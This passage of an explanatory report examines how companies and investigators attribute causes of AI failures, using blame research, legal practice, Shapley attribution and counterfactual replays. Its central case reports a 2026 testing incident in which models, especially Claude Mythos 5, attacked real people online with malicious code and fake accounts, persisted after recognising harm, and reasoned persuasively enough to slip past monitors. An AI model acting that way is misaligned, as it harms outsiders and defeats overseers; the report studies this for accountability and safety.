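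An attack makes the company a victim, which is usually less embarrassing than making a mistake. But it can bring duties that an ordinary bug does not. US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes their personal information, and newer laws add duties to report AI incidents. Customers and insurers will also want to know how the attacker got in, and the answer will be a fault in one of the four layers.

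### The company, the manager and the engineer

The company doesn't write its own postmortem. People in it do, and what is cheap for the company may be expensive for them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that honoring three hundred mistaken refund promises costs the retailer $180,000. If an engineer only deletes the old policy page, there is a 30% chance of a similar failure next year, for an expected loss of $54,000. Restoring human approval would cost $40,000 a year in staff time and cut the chance to 5%, for an expected loss of $9,000. The retailer does slightly better with the approval step, at a total of $49,000. But the $40,000 comes out of the product team's budget, and the $45,000 of avoided losses appears in someone else's. A head of product who is judged on that budget and on customer wait times has good reason to prefer the policy page as the explanation.

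People at different levels may also disagree sincerely. Gioia and Sims, in *Self‐serving Bias and Actor‐Observer Differences In Organizations*, investigated the tendency of subordinates to attribute their failures to circumstances and of managers to attribute the same failures to something about the subordinate. Hooghiemstra (2003), in *The Construction of Reality*, a study of how companies account for their results, gives one reason. The person who acted knows the history behind the act, while an observer mostly sees the act itself. The retailer's engineer remembers that her boss moved her to the launch in the week the policy changed, while her boss sees a page that she should have deleted.

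Engineers sometimes prefer a deeper cause to the narrow answer, because it can win them funding. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. Investigators said that IT directors use written reports to get resources from senior managers. In one case, a client's IT team wanted to carry out a particular recommendation, so the investigators made it the top priority in their report. That recommendation might also have helped a plaintiff show that the company's defenses had been inadequate.

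### Why a repaired technical fault is cheap

A narrow technical fault that engineers have already repaired is usually the least damaging cause to record. It requires no new spending, and customers can stop worrying. The fault is rarely blamed on a named person, and because it concerns one component, it gives little reason to doubt the company's other products.

It also leaves no unfinished work for a plaintiff to find. One lawyer gave Schwarcz and colleagues an example of the kind of report to avoid. It recommends nine measures, the client carries out three, and one of the other six would have prevented a later incident. Reports that name deeper causes tend to make recommendations like these. If the retailer records that its executives set launch dates without leaving time for tests, and nobody changes the practice, the report becomes evidence after another failure that the company had been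 warned.

Some technical faults are expensive, though. For a company that sells language models, a fault in the model may be the most expensive answer, because every customer uses the same model and retraining takes far longer than deleting a page. A bug in the surrounding software costs much less. Anthropic's finding that such bugs, not its models, had degraded Claude Code was therefore convenient, but that isn't evidence that it was wrong. The retailer rents its model, so it has the opposite interest, because blaming the model would shift the cost to the supplier.

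### How chief executives explain bad years

Research on annual reports can be used to check whether companies choose convenient explanations. Chief executives write a letter to shareholders each year explaining the company's results, and regulators and auditors control little of its content. Hooghiemstra reviews several decades of studies that counted the causes named in these letters.

Bettman and Weitz (1983) examined 181 shareholder letters published in 1972 and 1974. Managers attributed good results to lasting causes inside the company that they could control, and bad results to temporary outside causes that they could not. Staw, McKechnie and Puffer (1983) found much the same in letters from 87 companies for the 1977 financial year. The more a company's share price had fallen before the report came out, the more its managers blamed outside causes in the letter. Companies also tended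 to present bad news early and then move quickly to something better. An older study of 82 food-processing companies found that the less successful ones complained about the weather and government price controls.

The pattern is common but not universal. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated Bettman and Weitz's study in Singapore with similar results. But Belgian companies, while taking credit for successes, blamed failures on outside causes no more often than on internal ones. Dutch companies blamed outside causes less than American and British companies did.

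Blaming the outside world isn't necessarily dishonest either. Some psychologists think managers do it because they expect their plans to succeed, so when one fails, they look for whatever interfered with it. Outside causes can also be real, such as a recession that reduces sales. In *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?*, Gong, Hao and Wang studied a large sample of the sections of annual reports in which managers discuss results. They used a prediction model to divide outside explanations into a credible part and a strategic part, and found more of both at companies that were performing badly.

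Hooghiemstra also describes a study by Fiol (1995) that compared shareholder letters with internal planning documents. The internal documents mentioned more threats, and the letters mentioned more opportunities. This suggests that the audience affects what managers write about. The study is the closest parallel to the two versions of a postmortem, one for colleagues and one for the public.

The parallel with shareholder letters is limited because engineers can often reproduce a software failure and test what caused it, while a year's results have hundreds of causes that nobody can isolate. An AI company could not credibly blame its chatbot's errors on the weather. The distinction between inside and outside causes also fits postmortems badly. A serving bug is an inside cause, yet admitting one does a company little harm, because the company can control such bugs and investors care about that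 control.

### When accepting blame pays

Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens (2004) compared the explanations in annual reports from 1975 to 1995 with later share prices. Companies that attributed bad results to causes within their control had higher share prices a year later. In Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*, Lee says that taking responsibility for a bad event "makes the organization appear more in control". CFO, a magazine for finance executives, adds that if a company's own conduct was part of the problem, correcting it can be part of the solution.

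The study can't show that the admissions raised the prices, because companies with problems they can solve are more likely both to admit them and to recover. A 1984 paper by Salancik and Meindl, covering 18 years of reports, found that managers of companies with erratic results accepted blame more readily than managers of stable ones, apparently to look as if they were in control when they weren't. Among the erratic companies, those that blamed their surroundings later did worse.

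Experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. Emory University (2004) describes one in which a researcher named Mercer and a colleague had participants read that an earthquake had caused a retailer's bad results. The epicenter was right by the stores in one version and far away in another. Participants judged the company's future more gently when the excuse was plausible, and Mercer warned that self-serving explanations can backfire. Wei Chen likewise reports in UNSW BusinessThink's *How to manage investor reactions to earnings estimates* that when companies blame outside factors for bad news, investors react in the opposite way to what managers intended.

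This research supports admitting a fault that the retailer controls, but it doesn't favor one over another, so either the policy page or the launch date would do. Lee and colleagues' result therefore gives the retailer little reason to look past the internal cause that is easiest to admit. That may be why a company can sound candid in a postmortem without naming any decision by its executives.

A company can still gain by naming a deeper cause. If the chatbot makes false refund promises again next year, customers will no longer believe that an old page explains them. If employees have already told reporters about the refused tests, the narrow account becomes an implausible excuse. A new chief executive can blame the previous one's launch schedule without hurting their own standing. An executive who has already changed the schedule takes less risk in naming it as the cause, because they can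 say in the same statement that they have fixed it.

There is little evidence on how people respond to explanations of AI errors in particular. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies from a chatbot. Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error. But in one scenario, where the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving, they preferred an apology that acknowledged how the remark had made her feel to one that traced the bias to stereotypes in the training data. The study tested single conversations in which the chatbot then corrected itself, which are very different from a company's report on a serious failure.

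### How the public divides blame between people and machines

A company that wants to avoid blame also has to guess where the public will put it. Much of the research concerns cars that a person and a computer control together. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which such a car killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two drivers had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, object that drivers are blamed even for crashes they can't reasonably avoid, since people struggle to take over the instant automation fails. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

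*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared a car that drives itself with a car that a person drives. Participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for their mistakes, whether the situation was easier for the person or for the machine. This looks like the reverse of Awad's other finding, but in those crashes a human and a machine shared the same car, so participants could give the human the larger share of the blame. For this reason, a human in the loop may be useful to a company apart from any effect on safety.

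The total blame for a failure isn't fixed, so when attention moves to a machine, the blame on the person doesn't fall by as much as the blame on the machine rises. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, an experiment about drivers with AI assistants, participants rated responsibility for a crash with the assistant switched on or off. Switching it on lowered the driver's average rating by 28 points and raised the assistant's by 47.

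*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which participants judged a user, an AI system and sometimes its developer. Including the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. Participants also judged a developer who had skipped safety evaluations about as harshly as one who had run them and ignored the results for profit. The two stories also differed in how independently the AI acted, which may have affected the judgments. If the comparison holds, an executive gains nothing with the public by refusing to test. Refusing might still help in court, because a plaintiff would have no test results to find.

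*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gave mock jurors cases of harm involving generative AI. The jurors assigned some legal fault to the AI system itself in 97 of the 389 responses that passed the researchers' checks, or about a quarter. The share was 39.6% for a leaked manuscript and 37.1% for lost data, cases in which the researchers had made the company using the AI partly responsible. It was 15.6% for a fake kidnapping and 9.5% for a harmful weight-loss plan, cases in which the company using the AI had played no causal part.

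The researchers then looked at who took on the AI's share of the fault when jurors could no longer assign any to the AI. In an invented example, a juror first gives 40% to the developer, 20% to the company using the AI, 20% to the AI and 20% to the victim. Dividing the AI's share in proportion would leave 50%, 25% and 25%. If the victim ends up with 35%, that is ten points more than a proportional share. The study found that the victim or the user did take on more than a proportional share. A postmortem that blames "the AI" may therefore harm the customer, because courts, as Killoran and Park note, ask which people made which decisions, and someone has to take on the AI's share.

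All these participants judged short, invented stories that described what each party had done. Readers of a real postmortem get only the facts its writers chose to include, and a lawyer may have reviewed the draft.

### What lawyers keep out of writing

In US law, attorney-client privilege keeps communications between a client and a lawyer confidential when they concern legal advice. Work-product immunity protects material that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Both can extend to outside experts the lawyer hires, so after a cyberattack companies commonly have a lawyer hire the forensic investigators, hoping that opponents in a later lawsuit can't demand their findings. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

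The protection is uncertain. Courts have ordered the bank Capital One and the convenience-store chain Rutter's to hand over forensic reports, partly because the reports served ordinary business purposes as well as legal ones. Many lawyers responded by making sure that no report was written. None of the 23 lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because in it "we would have to document all the screw ups".

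When lawyers do allow a report, they usually help write it. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers also remove recommendations, partly because recommending a measure implies that its absence caused the incident. Some pass the findings on orally or write their own summaries, and investigators complained that these often contain errors.

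Such editing affects some causes more than others. A lawyer will leave in "The server was running version 4.2," which is a fact, but will probably cut "The company should have updated the server months ago," which is a judgment. Deeper causes are more likely to require such judgments, since a log can't show that a testing budget was inadequate. A rule that a report may contain only facts therefore favors proximate causes, even if nobody intends it to.

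Lawyers' choices also skew which incidents are documented. Several said they were more willing to request a full report when a company's security had been good than when it had been very poor. As a result, the companies with the most to learn are the least likely to have a full report. Lawyers have also steered clients toward investigators who don't know the clients' systems, because hiring a new firm strengthens the claim to privilege. Investigators complained that this slows the work, but it also keeps a firm that designed the client's defenses from investigating its own failure.

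Many lawyers justified these practices by saying that spoken advice was enough, and some described investigators' recommendations as boilerplate meant to sell further services. Confidentiality can also make people more candid. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the confidentiality of incident investigations whether or not a lawyer is in charge, and in return requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence.

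The researchers acknowledge that their interviews can't show how common these practices are. The interviews also concern American cyberattacks, for which insurers often send clients straight to a law firm. An AI failure caused by an attacker would be handled the same way, but a chatbot's mistake about a returns policy probably wouldn't be, at least until a customer threatened to sue. AI companies have published detailed postmortems that a cautious breach lawyer would presumably have advised against, so commercial pressure to explain a failure can outweigh the legal risk.

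### Many hands in the supply chain

The retailer's lawyer will soon notice that another company made the language model. When many parties contribute to a failure, it is hard to find the one responsible, which philosophers call the problem of "many hands". Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) lists it among four barriers to holding anyone accountable for computer failures. The other three are the habit of treating bugs as an unavoidable hazard of software, which makes somebody's mistake seem like nobody's fault; blaming the computer itself; and software makers' practice of claiming ownership while disclaiming liability.

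Cooper, Moss, Laufer and Nissenbaum applied the four barriers to machine learning in 2022. Responsibility is now also spread among the people who collect the data, train the model and build products on it. Besides blaming bugs, a company can now present a harmful answer as part of a statistical system's normal error rate. Some of these errors are unavoidable, but somebody still decided that the rate was low enough for that use.

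After the chatbot's refund promise, the model provider and the retailer can each make true statements that shift the cost to someone else. The provider can say that its model received last year's policy, and that its terms tell customers to check important answers. The retailer can reply that even last year's policy made refunds conditional, and that the model left out the condition. Both can add that the customer could have read the returns page.

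The provider and the retailer also face different stakes. If the provider admits that its model tends to drop conditions, every business using the model will want to know whether its own chatbot does the same, whereas a mistake in one retailer's document store concerns only that retailer. The retailer would like to blame the provider, but doing so raises the question of why it let a model it couldn't inspect promise refunds without supervision. If other courts follow the Air Canada ruling, customers can hold the retailer to what appears on its website even if the provider is at fault, so the retailer's best hope is to recover the money from the provider afterward, which their contract may rule out.

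People inside these companies may not feel that they are shifting blame. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that many did not think it was their job to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines. Developers build AI systems from modules that others have made, and this division of labor encouraged them to see possible harms as the responsibility of whoever came before or after them in the supply chain. An engineer who makes a general-purpose model can't know every use of it, and an engineer who adds it to a website can't see how it was trained. Both may therefore miss a harm that depends on the combination of training and use.

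Formal methods for dividing responsibility don't remove the problem. *Attributing Responsibility in AI-Induced Incidents* (Ge and Zhu, 2024) proposes an algorithm that takes claims about who is responsible, along with the facts and principles for and against them, and searches for the most coherent set. In the paper's medical example, a doctor follows an AI system's mistaken diagnosis. The algorithm divides responsibility differently depending on how strongly its users believed each claim at the start, and it can magnify a small difference in those beliefs. If the retailer and the provider each ran it with their own starting beliefs, they could each get a coherent answer that blamed the other.

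Better evidence would narrow the disagreement, but the two companies hold different parts of that evidence. The retailer has the chatbot's logs and the old policy page, and the provider has the records of how it trained and tested the model. Neither has to show the other what it has unless a contract or a court requires it.

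## Testing whether the model, the data or a product change caused a failure

The retailer and its model provider could settle part of their dispute over the chatbot's mistake with a counterfactual replay, in which investigators re-run a failure with one element changed to see whether it still occurs. They could first ask the same model the customer's question again, with this year's policy replacing the old page in the document store. If the refund promise disappears, the old page was a but-for cause. They could then restore the old page and try a different model. If the promise disappears again, the model was also a but-for cause.

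### How a replay works

Investigators first have to preserve everything that shaped the original answer. For the chatbot, that means the exact version of the model, the system prompt, the customer's messages, the passages the retrieval software found, the output of any other tools, and the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. A transcript contains only the customer's messages and the replies. If an engineer deleted the old page without keeping a copy, investigators can't restore it for a test.

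The next step is to reproduce the failure. The same question may produce a false promise in one run and a correct answer in the next, so a single good answer after a repair proves little. Investigators need a failure rate from many runs, especially when the rate is low. If the chatbot fails 2% of the time, 100 runs will show no failures about 13% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 2% rate from a 12% rate takes roughly 100 runs of each version, while telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 of each. A company may therefore never do enough runs to confirm a small effect, even though it can confirm a large one in an afternoon.

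Investigators then change one element, keep the rest as it was, and compare the rates. Replacing last year's policy page with this year's would change several elements at once, because the pages differ in date, layout and length as well as in the rule on assembled furniture. If the promise disappears after the swap, any of these differences could be the reason. Editing only the sentence about refunds would be a cleaner test.

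Replays are harder for agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take many actions in a row. An agent's failure may come after hundreds of actions, each of which depended on an outside system's response. If the agent did harm, investigators can't run it on the same systems again, so they have to simulate the responses. They also usually start the replay partway through, because running the whole task again may never reach the same point.

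### Dividing a rise between two changes

Suppose the retailer switched to the provider's new model and shortened the system prompt in the same week, and false refund promises rose from 1% of conversations about returns to 12%. Engineers replay the conversations with all four combinations of old or new model and old or new prompt.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 2% |
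| New model | 2% | 12% |

The failure rate rises by 11 percentage points in total, from 1% to 12%. An engineer who introduces the new model first sees the rate go from 1% to 2%, then to 12% when she adds the new prompt, so she attributes 1 point to the model and 10 to the prompt. A colleague who introduces the prompt first attributes, just as correctly, 1 point to the prompt and 10 to the model.

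The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to divide the result of a joint effort. It averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. For the model, that is ½ × [(2 − 1) + (12 − 2)], or 5.5 points, and the prompt also gets 5.5. This equal split is a convention, and no experiment could show it to be right, because each change adds only 1 point by itself and the other 9 appear only when both are present.

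The shares also depend on what counts as one change. Suppose the new prompt consists of two edits, and neither has any effect without the other. If the engineers enter them as separate factors, the Shapley value is 4 points for the model and 3.5 for each edit. The prompt's total share rises from 5.5 to 7 points and the model's falls from 5.5 to 4, although the software and the failure rates haven't changed. A provider that wanted to look less responsible could list the edits separately and give a good technical-sounding reason for doing so.

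So the provider can truthfully report that its model contributed 1 point, 4 points or 5.5, and the retailer can truthfully report that the model contributed 10. Whoever calculates the percentage can choose one that suits them, much as they could when naming a root cause, even though a percentage looks more objective. Publishing all four failure rates would make this harder. The rates also show that undoing either change would cut failures from 12% to 2%. Restoring the old prompt is probably quicker, but that doesn't make the prompt more to blame.

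### The UK AISI test incident

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, led to one of the most detailed replays published. In July 2026 the institute gave several models a cybersecurity exercise that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for its own model, Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the software project of someone unconnected to the exercise and made fake accounts to press that person to accept it. The institute says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

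If both bodies counted such runs the same way, the other models had only one in 79. They were attempting the same exercise, so this is some evidence that the model mattered.

There is also good evidence that the test set-up mattered. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safety filters, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. According to Cyber Daily, the institute admitted that it had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models toward more transgressive approaches. The institute's staff hadn't realized that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend, would need explicit instructions not to deceive outsiders. But Engadget's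 *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that an agent sometimes took the harmful route straight away even when it had instructions for the intended one, so the lack of a solution can't have been a necessary cause in those runs.

Another possible cause was that Mythos 5 mistook the people it was targeting for characters in the exercise, since it had referred to them as "personas". If so, the fix would be to label simulated and real systems more clearly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

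A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the software around it periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers used this feature by cutting off the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, summarizing it and editing the summary. In every replay, they replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16, and simulated every response from the outside world.

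After about four additions, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately about an attack, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack, even in all 25 replays with all 16 statements in the summary. Correcting the supposed mistake therefore didn't prevent the failure, at least from that point in the task.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 statements about who might suffer, which had no visible effect on their own. The attack continued in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues emphasize those three, which are worrying because a model should not attack anyone after an explicit prohibition. Someone defending the model could emphasize the other 22, in which the prohibition stopped the attack. The original exercise contained no such prohibition, so the result also supports the view that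 the institute's missing instructions were a cause. With so few replays, the true rate of attacks after the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

### Changing the model

The researchers also gave the edited summaries to other models. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in only three models, all from Anthropic.

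These replays are a limited test of the other models because each began with a record of what Mythos 5 had already done, and a model may continue a course of action that it would never have started. The institute therefore also ran an evaluation with 100 invented scenarios, in which the models began an exercise after a summary of failed attempts to solve it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Three newer Anthropic models did so in at most 1% of runs.

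The newer models' figures may be low because the models are better aligned, or because they recognized that their alignment was being tested. That second possibility appeared in Mythos 5's written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the newer Anthropic models' reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly described the tool responses as fabricated. As models get better at spotting simulations, replays show less about what they would do outside them.

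Opus 5, an Anthropic model, simulated the surroundings and classified the results, so the institute depended on Anthropic's own model to judge Anthropic's other models. Opus 5's classifications made Mythos 5 look bad, which probably makes favoritism less of a concern, but an error in the classifier could affect every result.

### How the institute and Anthropic divide the cause

Neither body gives a percentage. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats alignment as "an additional dimension" of the incident, alongside security, sandboxing (keeping a test closed off from outside systems) and monitoring. It says test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. On this view, the model's alignment explains the attack, and the test set-up explains why it reached real people. The institute has published both kinds of failing, although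 a testing body could more easily have discussed only the model.

Anthropic's account has changed more. Its first response, which Axios quoted in August, spoke of "the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. This treated the testing as the problem. Constellation Research interpreted the incident similarly in *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, writing that models don't necessarily go rogue by themselves but are easy to set up for an attack. Anthropic's October assessment still begins with the test conditions. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which it no longer allows as standard, and the model lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's publicly released models. But the assessment then examines the model's conduct, which Anthropic judged severe, according to Arghire (2026) in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

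Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic sells the newer models, so it has a commercial interest in the first explanation. The institute says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

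The incident resembles the refund example with its two changes. Without internet access, nobody outside the exercise would have been at risk, and with a model that stayed within its limits, internet access would probably have done no harm. In the institute's replays, though, the researchers varied only the model and the information it had. They didn't compare the broken exercise with a solvable one, which would have shown how much the missing solution added to the rate of attacks. The evidence about the model is therefore much more detailed than the evidence about the set-up, but nobody has shown that the model mattered more.

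### Incidents that Anthropic first called operational failures

Replays also led Anthropic to change the cause it gave for other failures. On July 30, 2026, before the institute's incident became public, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity exercises. Unlike the institute, Anthropic had not intended the models to have internet access. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, apparently because the models believed their targets were part of a simulation.

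In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on the beliefs stated in the models' reasoning. In the incident Anthropic considered most serious, Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in a public software library while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool outputs one at a time, without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

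The company then replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. When researchers strengthened the signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When they added a single line stating explicitly that the system was on the public internet, the model stopped attempting that route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

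A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the model's next move, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This difference may help explain why facts placed in a long summary had so little effect in the institute's replays.

Another incident had a different cause. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the exercise's fictional target. In its reasoning, the model recognized that the company was real but assumed the company had agreed to take part. The replays tested these two beliefs separately.

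| Change to the Opus 4.7 record | Replays in which it still accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on Opus 4.7's behavior, but evidence that the company had not given permission had a large effect. So the model's false assumption about permission was a cause of the attack, and clearer instructions would have been an effective fix for this model. Someone who read only the incident summaries would have seen two Claude models attacking real targets after the same kind of configuration error.

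Anthropic's revision went against its own interest, since "operational failure" would have left most of the blame with the supplier that built the exercises. The company still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### Causes that lie in training

A replay can show that a model caused a failure, but not why the model behaves that way. The cause may be the text it learned from, a reward signal that favored the wrong behavior, or a stage of training that failed to correct behavior learned in an earlier one. The right repair depends on which it was. A prohibition added to one exercise doesn't carry over to the next, but a change in training might affect every use of the model.

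The easiest way to investigate is to search the training records for similar behavior. Anthropic did this for the biased reasoning it had found in Mythos 5, searching records as far back as the Claude 4 series. It found examples in records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals. But the behavior did not become more common during this training, so Anthropic concluded that the training tasks probably did not reward it directly. It could not identify a single root cause.

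The steady rate counts against the simplest explanation, that reinforcement learning taught the model to reason its way past inconvenient evidence. The habit could still have come from an earlier stage of training, because the rate would also have stayed steady if reinforcement learning didn't change it. This kind of search can also miss cases, because investigators have to decide in advance what the behavior looks like and rely on another model to find it in far more text than people could read.

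Developers can get stronger evidence about the cause of a behavior by retraining the model without the suspected documents or reward signal and checking whether the behavior goes away. Anthropic instead added training tasks aimed at alignment and found that biased reasoning became less common on a test it had kept separate from training. This is evidence that the added tasks help, but only weak evidence about what caused the biased reasoning, because training can reduce a behavior without removing its original cause.

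The main obstacle is that training a leading model takes a lot of time and computing power, and an investigation may have to test several possible causes. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, for example, combined several changes. Testing four such changes in every combination would require 16 trained models, and more if the developers repeated each training run to allow for chance. Testing each change alone would require far fewer, but it could miss an effect that appears only when changes combine, like the extra 9 points in the refund example. Developers can reduce the computing needed by repeating only the last stage of training or by using smaller models, but they then have to assume that the large model would have behaved the same way.

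The institute has its own hypothesis about Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues examined the model's stated reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated and listed 15 kinds they considered clearly invalid. One of the most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. All of the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. The researchers suspect that training favored models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic, which has the training records, found no single cause.

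### Records and access that outsiders need

Most outside investigators have much less information than the institute had. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still nascent. It mentions research in which language models infer possible causes from published incident reports. The models have no basis for inferring the launch decision if a report's writers left it out.

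*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting processes are not enough to understand failures by agents. It says investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent uses. It also distinguishes between what an incident report should contain and what companies should keep and hand over on request. The material companies keep matters for replaying an incident, since no report could include a working copy of a model.

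For the retailer's chatbot, a full investigation would need the following, including some records of training and of company decisions.

| Question | What investigators need | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy did the model receive? | Activity logs that include the retrieved text | Retailer |
| Why did retrieval pick the old page? | The search tool's settings and a copy of the document store | Retailer or its software supplier |
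| Would the previous model have kept the condition? | Both versions of the model, still in working order | Provider |
| Did training reward confident answers? | Training records and reward scores | Provider |
| Did anyone expect the problem? | Test results, messages and minutes | Both companies |

Investigators need to be particularly careful with logs of a model's reasoning. These logs were essential to both investigations of Mythos 5, but they also contained the claim that the targets were simulated. Anthropic found that some of its new monitoring software, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed Mythos 5's attack on the software library because the reasoning was persuasive. An investigator who has the log but can't run the model has the same problem, because she can't test the explanation she reads.

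The institute could test this because it had unusual access: it could run the models with safety filters off and read their full reasoning, and it already had the original records because the failure had happened on its own systems. Under its agreement with Anthropic, a few researchers at each organization could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive information. Both organizations have also turned to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers Anthropic's own incidents and initially runs for eight weeks. It gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

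Records from outside the period can matter a great deal. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some of those with internet access. The company noticed the omission while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If METR had asked only for the three incidents Anthropic already knew about, the fourth might not have been found.

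Companies can agree to such terms, but a customer of an AI company usually has no comparable agreement. Suppose the provider has retired the old model by the time the retailer investigates the false refund promises. The retailer can still run the new model with both prompts, which will show that the new prompt raised failures from 2% to 12%. It can't run the old model with the new prompt, which would have shown that the new model made just as large a difference. The retailer can therefore prove only one cause by replay, its own change to the prompt. If the provider kept a copy of the old model, it could run the missing test, but it has little reason to offer.

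## What AI companies' own postmortems name as the cause

Outsiders who can't reproduce a failure have to rely on what the company says about it, and most companies say very little. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that its editors compile mainly from news stories. The copy downloaded for the study in March 2025 contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. In 71.5% of the incidents, the database named both who developed the system and who deployed it, so someone could usually have explained what went wrong.

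### How often companies explain a failure

Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports they consider responses to an incident. They define a response as an official public statement from someone allegedly responsible. They had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues read everything the database held on those incidents and found that only five of the 163 met the definition. (One passage of the paper gives the figure as five of 64, but the paper's percentages match 163.) The others recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and other outsiders, or comments a company made only because a journalist or regulator asked.

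In those comments, companies often blamed a third party or the user. When reporters accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-written articles under invented names, its publisher blamed a supplier that had promised humans wrote them. The developer of an algorithm for predicting sepsis, which made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, said its customers had been able to tailor the model. In the five official responses, including Microsoft's blog post about its racist chatbot Tay, the companies promised to learn from the failure but didn't say what they had learned or would do differently.

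Incidents in which one company both developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. The researchers also found no response from a large technology company when another business had deployed its language model, as in the retailer's case. These figures describe the database, not AI failures in general, because the editors rely on English-language news and a few people submit many of the reports. The data also predate all eight company explanations in the table below.

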